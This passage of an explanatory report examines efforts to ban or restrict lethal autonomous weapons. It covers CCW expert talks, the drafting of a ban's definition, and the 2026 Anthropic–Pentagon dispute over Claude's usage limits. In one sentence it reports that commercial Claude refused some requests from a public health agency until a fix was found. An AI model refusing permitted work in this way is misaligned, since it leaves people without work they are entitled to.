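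Panama suggested that states consider Article 8 of the convention, which lets a majority of the parties have the UN call a conference on a new protocol. Human Rights Watch, using a count by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, reported that 70 parties favoured negotiations in September, which is already a majority. But Article 8 also requires the conference to adopt any protocol the same way states adopted the convention, which was by consensus. So a majority could probably force a negotiation but not adopt a protocol over other states' objections.

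### Ban some, restrict the rest

Most serious proposals have two tiers. The first bans some autonomous weapons, and the second sets conditions on the rest, such as limits on where and for how long they may operate. This structure is attractive because it treats an anti-missile gun on a ship differently from a drone that hunts people in a town. France told the September meeting that the experts' report confirms this approach.

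Supporters of a two-tier structure disagree about what the upper tier should prohibit. In 2023 the United States, Britain and five allies proposed a version that would prohibit only weapons that existing law already makes unlawful, such as weapons that nobody can aim at a specific military target. The ICRC's version would also prohibit some weapons that a careful commander could lawfully use today.

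Restating existing law would not prohibit most search-and-strike drones. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that the rule of distinction limits how, when and where armies may use autonomous weapons, but cannot justify a blanket ban on existing or near-future ones. That seems right as a reading of current law because, as Schmitt argued, a commander can send even a crude drone somewhere without civilians. Supporters of a wider ban therefore need new law, and they need to explain why existing law isn't enough.

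### What the experts agreed in September

The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts met formally for 30 days over three years to work on a "set of elements", meaning possible contents for a future agreement. The UN disarmament office's meeting page (UNODA, 2026) lists drafts from 7 July and 3 September, and the final report. Delegations changed so much of the text in the last few days that commentary on the drafts can make the final version seem stronger than it is.

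The chair's working text, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), sets out the prohibitions. One forbids using autonomous weapons to attack civilians or civilian property. Another forbids using such a weapon if its effects cannot be anticipated and limited as humanitarian law requires. According to Human Rights Watch, the final report still restricts systems that cannot comply with that law.

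Neither prohibition adds much to existing law. Armies may not attack civilians with any weapon, and Additional Protocol I already counts an attack as indiscriminate if the attacker cannot limit its effects as the law requires. The word "anticipated" perhaps adds a little, because it focuses on whether the people launching the drone can predict what it will do. Someone who releases a drone over a region that nobody has observed for a week would have trouble meeting that test. But a good lawyer could reach the same conclusion from the existing duty to take precautions.

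The requirement for human control is more interesting. The December text used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the group on 1 September, describes what the July draft meant by it:

- a responsible chain of command, so that a person can assess whether an attack is lawful
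- limits on the type of target, the area, the duration, the scale and the number of attacks
- assurance that only a person can change the weapon's targets or mission
- a way to deactivate or neutralise the weapon

These measures would restrict a search-and-strike drone but not ban it. An army could send one to attack tanks in a particular valley for 30 minutes, with at most two strikes and a timer that disarms it afterwards. No person would choose which tanks it hit. But the army would have to stop software from extending the search to the next valley if it found no tanks in the first.

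The final report keeps a requirement for human judgement and control but appears to have lost part of this detail. After its adoption, France said that limits on a system changing its own mission were among the missing matters that needed more work. Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on how to apply human judgement. The wording also seems to have changed. American and Turkish delegates referred to "control and human judgment", although Human Rights Watch had urged states to apply "human" to both nouns. The change may mean little, but a government could use it to argue that software may exercise some of the control. Italy's delegate said that people can exercise judgement and control "directly or indirectly", which seems to include choosing the limits before launch.

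Whether this requirement goes beyond existing law is disputed. *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, describes how the chair moved it from the draft's section on existing humanitarian law to its section on obligations specific to autonomous weapons. This suggests he saw something new in it. Turkey denies in its statement that the requirement is new. The final report supports Turkey at least in presenting control and judgement as means of complying with existing law. If a commander can comply with that law without choosing each target, the report gives little basis for a duty to choose each one.

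| Provision | What happened to it | Does it go beyond existing humanitarian law? |
|---|---|---|
| No attacks on civilians with autonomous weapons | Apparently kept | No |
| No use if effects cannot be anticipated and limited | Apparently kept | Barely |
| Control and human judgement | Kept, with less detail | Disputed |
| Use and likely effects must be understandable | Kept | Slightly, by spelling out what users need to know |
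| No making or transferring of weapons that cannot comply | Deleted on 3 September | Yes |
| Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable systems | Deleted before adoption | Yes, as specific technical requirements |

Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. It says the final version drops references to design and development, ethical considerations, and international law other than humanitarian law. That last cut confines the text to armed conflict, so it doesn't cover police forces that buy such drones.

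The United States gave a more technical explanation for its changes. On 3 September its delegate said that the group must state existing legal principles accurately and clearly mark anything that is *not* existing law, since states belong to different treaties. This concern is reasonable, because a sloppy restatement could weaken a good existing rule or let one government accuse another of breaking a rule it never accepted. But correcting legal wording doesn't require deleting every proposal for new law, and the campaigners had come for those proposals.

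Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute, leaving the result well below his country's expectations. The chair called the result "monumental" because all sides had agreed on it after more than ten years. The report records a common starting point that did not exist before. But it belongs with the political declarations, because it creates no legal duties and leaves open the nature of any future agreement.

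### The two missing clauses

In August, before the last round of cuts, the ICRC told the expert group that the July draft was a good enough basis for negotiations but that a treaty would need two more provisions. Either provision would change what armies may do with a search-and-strike drone.

The first would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. It covers weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", as well as any whose target profile represents a person. The wording closely follows the definition in the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. If Alexander Kokhanovskyy's drones selected soldiers near Bakhmut, as he claimed, the prohibition would forbid the attack he described, even if every person in the area was a lawful target. A drone that selects a tank would not fall under this clause merely because a crew is inside.

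The second clause would confine autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, missiles, warships and military radars. It would rule out programming a drone to find propane tanks, or civilian buses that sometimes carry soldiers, but would still allow the Harpy to hunt military radars. The clause appeared in the chair's texts of May and December 2025 but not in the July draft that followed.

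Together, the two clauses would turn the ICRC's practical concerns into a rule that a soldier can understand. A drone would be allowed to look for tanks by itself, but not for people or for vehicles that civilians also use. A commander would no longer have to predict whether a bus will still be carrying soldiers in 20 minutes, because a person would have to select the bus as a target.

The clauses would also require an army under heavy jamming to give up attacks on soldiers on foot and on civilian vehicles in military use, even where those attacks might be lawful today. Both are common targets near the front in Ukraine. Russia's argument that existing law is enough is partly persuasive here, because under existing law an attack's legality depends on its circumstances, while the clauses would forbid a whole category of attacks.

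Yet the clauses cover the targets that software handles worst. There is little published evidence that drones can tell soldiers from civilians or recognise a surrender, so the ICRC seems right to seek a ban on targeting people, even though it would sometimes prevent a lawful attack. Human Rights Watch shares that aim but told the experts that the ban could wait for the negotiations, which was a sensible tactic only if negotiations were coming.

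### The votes and the November conference

No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly, and resolutions on autonomous weapons have won large majorities there. The Assembly adopted its first in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Russia and India voted against it, while China, Israel and Turkey abstained. A second resolution, in December 2024, passed by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, and led to open consultations in New York the following May. In November 2025 the Assembly's disarmament committee approved a third by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The United States, which had supported the first resolution, joined Russia in voting against the third.

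These votes are good evidence that most governments want something done. They don't show much about what those governments would accept, because the resolutions called for consultations and further work without requiring any state to give up a weapon. Assembly resolutions of this kind also don't legally bind the states that vote for them, so a government could support all three and still buy search-and-strike drones.

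The CCW parties met for their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on a binding protocol. JURIST cites a count by Stop Killer Robots of 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. The September count found 76 states, including non-members of the CCW, in favour of moving to negotiations. That count used a stricter standard, so the difference doesn't show that 22 governments changed their minds.

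The proposal failed under the consensus rule. On Saturday 21 November the parties instead gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument. They put off deciding, until the experts have drafted it, whether it will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. ABC News reports that activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language, and that Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations to begin by the end of 2026.

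Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" while conceding that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called it a significant step forward. They have a point, because under the old mandate the experts were to formulate elements of an instrument, and under the new one they are to develop the instrument itself. States, including those that oppose a treaty, will now spend two years discussing wording that could go into one.

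The case for pessimism is stronger, though. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Beatrice Fihn, who founded the legal advocacy group Lex International, described the decision as putting the problem off for two more years. Postponing the question of legal force also weakens the drafting, because governments don't know whether they are writing a law or a set of recommendations. Some will resist strict wording in case it becomes binding, and others may accept it only because they expect it won't.

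When the experts finish, they can recommend a binding protocol, but the parties will again need consensus to adopt one. A CCW protocol takes effect six months after 20 states accept it. Even if the talks succeed on schedule, a ban made this way is unlikely to bind any state before 2029, and it would bind only the states that join.

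## How does the wording of a ban decide which drones it covers?

A government that accepts a ban on autonomous weapons gives up only the weapons the ban's definition covers, so diplomats can spend most of a day on where to put one adjective. Liu (2025), in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, still listed the definition among the main disagreements at the UN and thought the experts might never settle them. Eleven months later, the experts agreed on the wording of paragraph 25 of their report. Their chair calls it a "working characterization", and later talks may change it.

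### One drone, five uses

Suppose an army buys a drone with a camera, a warhead and software that recognises armoured vehicles. The software does not change itself in flight. Crews use identical copies of this drone in five ways:

- *Single vehicle.* The operator marks one vehicle on the screen and the drone homes in on it.
- *Column.* The operator marks a column of ten vehicles and the drone picks one of them.
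- *Area.* The operator enters an area and the class "armoured vehicle", and the drone attacks whatever matches.
- *Veto.* The operator enters the same area and class, but the drone shows its choice and waits ten seconds, during which the operator can cancel the strike.
- *Switched off.* A technician turns self-selection off in the settings, so the operator has to mark every vehicle, but the software stays on board.

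The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". The single-vehicle and column attacks are semi-autonomous because the drone is "intended to only engage" a target or specific group that the operator has selected. The area attack is autonomous because a class of target is not a specific group. The veto attack is also autonomous because the definition explicitly includes weapons that an operator can override.

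However, the directive classifies weapons rather than individual attacks, so the area mode alone subjects this drone to the senior review. The drone with that mode switched off avoids the review only if it has no mode in which it is "intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". It isn't obvious whether a mode disabled in the settings still counts as intended. A Pentagon working group can advise on such cases.

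Paragraph 25 covers a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without its operator intervening. Under subparagraph (a), a system still fits this characterization if people only describe possible targets beforehand, but not if they determine the specific target or the "specific group of targets". The characterization therefore excludes the single-vehicle and column attacks but includes the area attack. It also includes the veto attack, because the drone can complete that attack while the operator does nothing.

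The ICRC's older definition covers any weapon with autonomy in its "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets (quoted in a briefing by UNA-UK, 2018, a British association that supports the UN). It probably covers the column attack, because the operator cannot choose, "or even know, the specific target", as the ICRC (2026) says of users of such weapons.

Under China's 2022 proposal, a weapon is "unacceptable" only if it meets all five criteria, one of which is that it evolves by itself. The drone in the example does not evolve, so none of its five uses would count as unacceptable.

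Britain's defence ministry counts limits set in advance as human involvement. An operator who enters an area and a class of target has set such limits, so even the area attack is probably not "fully autonomous" by the ministry's definition.

| Use | US directive | Paragraph 25 | ICRC | China (2022) | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single vehicle | Semi-autonomous | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside |
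| Column | Semi-autonomous | Outside | Probably inside | Outside | Outside |
| Area | Autonomous | Inside | Inside | Outside | Probably outside |
| Veto | Autonomous | Inside | Inside | Outside | Outside |
| Switched off | Depends on whether anyone intends to use the mode | Unclear | Unclear | Outside | Outside |

A definition can cover a weapon without forbidding it. The American directive, the UN report and the ICRC would all allow the area attack under conditions. The Chinese and British definitions have the strictest consequences but cover the fewest weapons. China would prohibit the weapons its definition describes, and Britain says it won't develop those described by its own.

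### Capability or use

On 4 September, a few hours before the experts adopted their report, the chair read out the understandings on which they had agreed to paragraph 25. According to the United Nations transcript, he said that the words "is capable of" apply to everything that follows them. He also said that a system's purpose and primary function make no difference, and that the group had considered proposals to take them into account but had not adopted any.

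Those proposals came up in the debate on 31 August, recorded in another United Nations transcript. India wanted to replace "can" with "designed to". The chair objected that armies have often used weapons for something other than their original purpose. His example was the 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun, which proved extremely good at destroying tanks. Intentions are also hard to establish. If the ban depended on what a drone was designed to do, a manufacturer could describe the drone in its manual as a tool for hitting marked vehicles and mention the area mode as an extra.

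The chair's revision that afternoon briefly dropped the word "can", so the paragraph referred to components that "operate together to" identify, select and engage a target. Ireland warned that readmight take this to refer to the system's design and intent. Britain, Pakistan, Russia and the United States also wanted "can" back. Russia and the United States oppose a binding treaty, so their support for the word doesn't imply support for a broad ban. The American delegate also thought "can" might make it easier for others to accept the word "lethal".

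A capability test prevents an army from exempting a drone by promising to use it with restraint. But if "capable" includes what a drone could do after someone changes a setting, the switched-off drone meets the test, and so does every copy that crews are using to hit single vehicles. Yet subparagraph (a) excludes a system when people determine its target, which depends on how they use it. The same drone would then count as an autonomous weapon in the depot and stop being one when an operator marked a vehicle.

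One sensible way to reconcile the two would be to apply the capability test to duties about the weapon itself, such as testing it and training its operators, and the exclusion to duties about a particular attack. The chair's understandings do not make this distinction, so a government could reasonably argue for either reading of the switched-off drone.

A treaty would also have to define when a drone counts as having a capability that someone must first switch on or install. A technician might need ten seconds to change a setting, or an hour to load new software. Ukrainian firms already develop recognition software that fits many models, so a definition that counted possible software updates would cover almost any drone with a camera and a decent computer. If the definition counted only current settings, an army could exempt its whole fleet in an afternoon by changing them, then change them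 back the next morning. A workable rule might count whatever a crew can switch on in the field without new parts or software. That would cover a drone with the capability switched off but not an ordinary camera drone.

### How many verbs

According to Sari's *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), most definitions of autonomous weapons depend on the ability to select and engage targets without human intervention. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), a post based on that paper, calls the ability to select the "definitional core". Under Paragraph 25, a system must be able to *identify* targets as well as select and engage them.

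Read literally, the extra verb "identify" makes the definition narrower. A commander who knows that a valley contains no friendly or civilian armoured vehicles might claim to have identified every armoured vehicle there as hostile before launch, so that the drone only selects and engages. This argument is weak because, under the chair's understandings, paragraph 25 covers a class of targets when the system itself works out which objects to attack. The American directive avoids the problem by defining target selection as identifying a target for engagement. The ICRC's older definition does much the same by treating searching, detecting, identifying and tracking as parts of selection.

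The word "engage" matters more for the example. Suppose the drone shows its choice and waits for the operator. Paragraph 25 covers the drone if it strikes when the ten seconds run out, but not if it holds fire, because it then needs a human decision to engage. The screen and software could be identical in both cases. "Engage" also helps exclude software that only recommends targets to people. Australia's delegate understood that the paragraph was not meant to cover systems that only supply information to an autonomous weapon.

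An army might try to avoid the definition by dividing the work between two drones, with one finding a vehicle and the other hitting it. Earlier drafts covered this with the phrase "functionally integrated" components, which some delegations found obscure. The chair replaced the phrase with "operate together" in his 31 August revision. Pakistan accepted the change on the understanding that the components could be spread across separate units, so two drones working as a pair would count as one system.

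### What "lethal" excludes

The word "lethal" is in the expert group's mandate, but many delegations dislike it. One objection is that lethality is an effect of using a weapon, not a characteristic of the weapon. In September 2025 the chair tried to answer this objection by defining "lethal" as "the capacity to cause death to a person", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. His draft added that a system still counts if someone uses it only to injure people or damage objects.

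On 31 August 2026 the chair proposed the phrase "with lethal force" and said he needed it to get consensus. Panama asked whether a weapon would fall outside the definition if it took a civilian's limb but not their life. Pakistan could consider the phrase only if it described the kind of force the system can apply. If the outcome decided whether a weapon was covered, nobody could tell until after it had fired. Brazil suggested "physical force" instead, and Switzerland suggested "force". The chair's understandings of 4 September extend the capability test to "the manner of engagement", which supports Pakistan's reading.

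On that reading, the word "lethal" doesn't change which of the five uses a ban covers. A warhead that can destroy an armoured vehicle can kill the crew, so a drone carrying one is lethal even if the vehicle it hits is empty. The ban would not cover a drone that only jams radios.

China's proposal that day would have excluded far more. It would have limited the paragraph to systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons". Its delegate gave the example of a device that marks targets or lights up a battlefield and could, in extreme circumstances, hit and kill somebody. Nobody at the meeting seems to have wanted to regulate such devices, so the concern was fair. But the drone in the earlier example is designed primarily to destroy vehicles, and its owner could describe the crew's deaths as incidental. The wording would therefore exclude all five uses, as well as any other drone designed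 to hunt tanks, trucks or radars. It would still cover drones designed to hunt soldiers on foot, but only if their makers admitted that purpose.

### When describing a target counts as choosing it

The operator in the area attack has chosen a place, a launch time and a kind of vehicle. Those choices may be enough human involvement under the British wording, but they are not enough under paragraph 25.

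The experts had settled most of this by the end of 2025. The December draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), keeps a system inside the characterization even if a human operator "sets the parameters of the target(s)", and it has no exception for targets that people had determined. It would arguably have covered the column attack, since the operator sets a parameter ("one of these ten") and the drone does the rest. A later draft added that exception, which excludes the column attack.

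Delegates then argued over where to put the word "specific". The chair wanted "specific group of targets", while the ICRC, Panama, Bangladesh and others preferred "group of specific targets". Bangladesh said that a specific group might still let the system find its own targets within a broader category, whereas a group of specific targets means that a human has determined each one. Under Bangladesh's wording, an operator who marked the column would have determined the targets only if they intended the drone to hit all ten vehicles. If the operator left the drone to pick a single vehicle, the ban would cover the attack because no human had determined the target.

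The chair replied that this word order would make "group" pointless, because a group of specific targets is just several specific targets. Japan agreed. They were right, but the other side more or less wanted that result. Mexico and Austria were happy to drop "group" and refer only to a specific target or targets.

The chair's wording remained, but his understandings limit it. A specific group is one that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack "have themselves determined", such as a particular formation they have identified. A class of targets from which the system chooses does not qualify. This definition is very close to the American directive's "specific target group".

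One way to tell a group from a class is to imagine that an eleventh vehicle turns up after launch. Hitting it would be an error in the column attack, because it doesn't belong to the group, but in the area attack it is as good a target as any other. An operator who draws a box around ten parked tanks and tells the drone to attack "armoured vehicles" in the box is somewhere between these cases. If the drone arrives within two minutes, the operator has in practice specified the group, but if it arrives in two hours, the operator has specified an area.

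On 31 August, Ireland pointed out that an operator's original assessment of the target becomes less reliable the longer a system operates and the further it goes. Brazil had proposed adding a reference to the time and circumstances of the attack, and the chair responded by adding "and the moment of engagement". A system would then have fallen outside the wording only if people determined both the target and the moment of engagement.

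This addition would have covered many ordinary weapons. Singapore pointed out that nobody launching a missile or torpedo at a moving target can determine exactly when it will hit. Turkey objected that fire-and-forget weapons and loitering munitions would count as autonomous weapons even when a human had designated the target. Britain listed mines, which their victims set off, along with loitering munitions and guided bombs, and suggested "circumstances of engagement" instead. The United States preferred "the timing of the attack". By the end of the day, the chair had still not chosen between the two.

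His understandings of 4 September specify who has to form the group but not how long it remains valid. Suppose the operator marks the column at noon and the drone circles out of contact until three. By then the vehicles may have scattered, and an ambulance may have stopped among them. Unless the paragraph is read as including a time limit, the operator has still determined a specific group, so the drone falls outside the characterization even though it chooses a target three hours later.

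### Too narrow to forbid anything

China's definition of an "unacceptable" weapon is narrow enough to leave out Russia's later V2Us. These drones flew without a modem, so nobody could stop one after launch, which meets one of China's five criteria. But a drone is "unacceptable" only if it meets all five, including evolving by itself. An engineer could keep a drone outside the ban by freezing its software before launch or by adding a receiver for a stop signal, even one that Ukrainian jamming would usually block. China and Russia could both sign a ban on these terms without giving up the area attack.

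The word "fully" has a similar effect in the British statement. If setting limits in advance counts as human involvement, a weapon is fully autonomous only if nobody tells it where to go or what to look for. An army would hardly want such a weapon, so a promise not to build one is easy to keep, but it has little to do with the drones people are worried about.

A narrow ban is still defensible. China would regulate the "acceptable" weapons, and strict regulation of a large category might do more good than a ban on it that the major powers reject. France's ambassador made a related point on 31 August, noting that a system outside paragraph 25 is still subject to humanitarian law. But under a narrow ban, regulation would have to provide nearly all the restrictions, and the word "ban" would mislead the public about what states had agreed.

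### Wide enough to cover missile defences

Under a plain reading of paragraph 25, a ship's Phalanx gun in automatic mode is an autonomous weapon, because it can perform all three functions and no person has determined the specific missile it fires at. If a treaty banned everything in that paragraph, navies would have to switch off a defence they have relied on for decades, which no major navy would accept.

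On 31 August, Czechia said it did not want the characterization to automatically include air and missile defences, or the active protection systems that shoot down projectiles aimed at vehicles. These systems have to react faster than a person can. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* similarly says that critics of autonomous weapons use an "overly broad definition".

The problem extends to attacking weapons. The American think tank CNAS (2021) describes two-stage munitions: an operator selects a group of targets, and the munition releases smaller ones over it that each pick their own target. This is the column attack with older technology. By CNAS's account, the US military has used weapons with some autonomous functions for eight decades, including a radar-guided glide bomb that it used against ships in 1945. Bangladesh's wording, "group of specific targets", would probably have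 covered the two-stage munitions, which helps to explain why some governments cared so much about the order of four words.

One remedy is to keep the definition broad and exempt certain uses. The American directive does this by exempting supervised defences such as the Phalanx from senior review. The exemption's conditions are fairly tight, but they depend on how the army intends to use the weapon. Under looser conditions, an army could call the area attack "local defence" of a base ten kilometres away.

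The ICRC would keep the wide definition but pair it with narrow prohibitions. In its August working paper, it asks states not to weaken paragraph 25 or reduce its scope. The Phalanx could keep shooting down missiles, because the ICRC lists missiles among the military objects it would still allow as targets.

Czechia's remedy, leaving defensive systems out of the definition, is simpler than the other two but has a drawback they avoid. A weapon outside the definition is exempt from every duty that depends on it, including the duties to test the weapon in realistic conditions and to train its operators. Missile defences, such as the Patriot battery that shot down the British Tornado, need that testing and training as much as drones do.

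## Can the company that makes the software forbid it?

A company that sells AI software can require its customers to agree not to use it in autonomous weapons. That rule covers only the company's product and the customers who accept its terms, and breaking it is a breach of contract rather than a war crime. But the company can adopt the rule quickly, without needing the agreement of 127 other parties.

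A supplier can restrict its software by contract, usually through a usage policy that lists what customers may not do. It can also train the software to refuse certain requests, or stop supplying it. All three came up in the 2026 dispute between Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

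### What Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for military work allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not mass surveillance of Americans or "lethal autonomous warfare". That autumn, officials told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

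Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why on 26 February 2026. His *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) counts a weapon as fully autonomous if it chooses and attacks targets by itself, leaving people "out of the loop entirely". He called partially autonomous weapons, like those in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy. So Anthropic apparently had no objection in principle to a drone that proposes targets and waits for approval. It is less clear whether the refusal covered a search-and-strike drone whose operator can cancel the attack, since that operator is not entirely out of the loop.

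The refusal to support autonomous weapons wasn't meant to be permanent. Amodei wrote that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's best AI systems are not reliable enough to power them and the necessary guardrails don't exist yet. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability, but the Pentagon had not accepted. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), published the next day, objects to autonomous weapons because current models would endanger soldiers and civilians. It objects to mass surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights, which better software would not change.

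A more reliable Claude would therefore remove most of the objection, but perhaps not all of it. In an essay that January, Amodei had also called for "bright red lines" on autonomous weapons to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism", and reliable weapons would be more useful to an oppressive government than unreliable ones. Neither February statement specifies how reliable a model would have to be. Until the two sides agreed on a standard, Anthropic would in practice decide when its own restriction ended.

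### Who decides what is lawful

The Pentagon and Anthropic were mainly arguing about who would decide how the military could use Claude. The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in deploying autonomous weapons but wanted to use AI for "all lawful purposes", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered in January that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow "any lawful use". In a post on 27 February, he accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

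There is a good democratic argument for Hegseth's position. Voters can remove a government that fights badly or cruelly, but not a company's chief executive. Anthropic accepted part of this argument. Amodei wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. His later statement, *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), describes the two exceptions as limits on broad areas of use, not on particular operations.

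The word "lawful" rules out very little, because no treaty specifically forbids a drone that selects its own targets, and neither does Directive 3000.09. Parnell's assurance described the department's intentions at the time, which it could change without asking anyone.

The Pentagon also worried about uncertainty during operations. Thayer (2026), writing in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* for a think tank allied with the administration, argues that a supplier creates such uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, gave two examples. He said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. According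 to media reports in the court record, the operation was the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

If Michael's account of the meeting is right, his concern was reasonable. A crew facing incoming missiles would not have time for a phone call, though officers planning a campaign might. The second example is weaker because Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use of Claude, and Michael named nothing the company had done to stop it.

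### Two designations and two rulings

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act, a law on essential supplies, to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to label the company a danger to national security while also treating its product as essential to national security.

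Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology and gave the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. Anthropic says the government had never before publicly applied this designation to an American company.

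The formal designations relied on two laws with different wording, which largely explains why two courts ruled differently. The older law covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in the Northern District of California, ruled that Anthropic did not fit that description. She also found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. Michael's email to Anthropic the day after Hegseth signed the designation counted against the government, because it said of the contract, "we are very close here".

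The second law, passed in 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, wrote that Congress never meant the law to apply to a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the label.

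The judges also considered whether Anthropic could switch Claude off in the middle of an operation. The company cannot reach, alter or shut down a model already running on the Pentagon's systems, and its restrictions there are purely contractual. The government eventually stopped relying on the risk of a shutdown and argued instead that Anthropic might deliver a sabotaged update. The appeals court took a related concern seriously, because the company's training shapes how each new version behaves and the Pentagon can't use old versions forever. Training can restrict what a customer does with a model. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency, used the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests until Anthropic and its partners worked out a fix.

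On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The second designation stands in the meantime. The Pentagon's chief technology officer said in September that the department had already moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026).

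Neither side disputes that the Pentagon may buy its AI elsewhere. They are litigating whether it may also penalise a supplier for its terms, which affects how much a refusal costs the supplier. Anthropic told the California court that reinstating the government's measures could reduce the company's 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

### The terms in NSPM-11

Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June that sets terms for every AI supplier to the armed forces and intelligence agencies. The memorandum, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that service members depend on, or prevent its use. Companies also may not materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

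If a company hosted a model on its own servers and discovered that a military customer was using it to select targets, in breach of the contract, it could normally cut off access that day. NSPM-11 would require the company to give up that ability before the model went into service, though it could still complain, sue or decline to sell the next version. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* calls this restriction the memorandum's most striking provision, since it applies even if the company has safety concerns. The restriction would have changed little for Anthropic, which already had no way to switch off the Pentagon's copy of Claude.

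The memorandum also directs agencies to terminate contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly act against its policies. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), takes this to cover companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum doesn't mention usage policies. Hegseth's January order already requires contracts to allow any lawful use, so it may not help a company much to argue that a promise it can enforce only by suing isn't a "capability to prevent use".

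Agency heads can waive the termination rule for up to a year at a time. Breaking Defense notes that a waiver could let the National Security Agency keep using Claude Mythos, a more powerful Anthropic model. A supplier whose product is hard to replace therefore still has some bargaining power. The memorandum applies only to agencies, so a company that sells nothing to them can still forbid any use of its software.

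### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting. It had banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when it dropped those words from its policy but kept a ban on using its products to develop weapons. In its public account of the 2026 agreement, OpenAI listed directing autonomous weapons among its red lines, as Anthropic had.

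The contract wording OpenAI published is much weaker than that. It allows any lawful use, and forbids the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Since the Pentagon's directive doesn't require a person to choose each target, the clause adds very little to the department's own rules. OpenAI replied to critics that the contract holds the Pentagon to the policies in force when it was signed, which would at least protect against a later, looser directive.

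OpenAI's technical arrangements may matter more. It said its models would run only in the cloud, not on board weapons, and it would keep operating its own safety software. A drone that has lost its radio link can't use a model in a distant data centre, although the model could pick targets for drones that remain connected. Amodei dismissed the safety software as "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo, and later apologised for the memo's tone. The software may also conflict with NSPM-11, because blocking a soldier's request resembles a capability to prevent use.

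A company can withdraw its own promise without anyone's consent, as Google did. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let its contract lapse and pledged not to develop AI for weapons whose main purpose is to injure people. The Pentagon continued Maven with other companies. In February 2025 Google deleted the pledge, and two of its executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, wrote that democracies should lead in developing AI.

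### What a refusal can achieve

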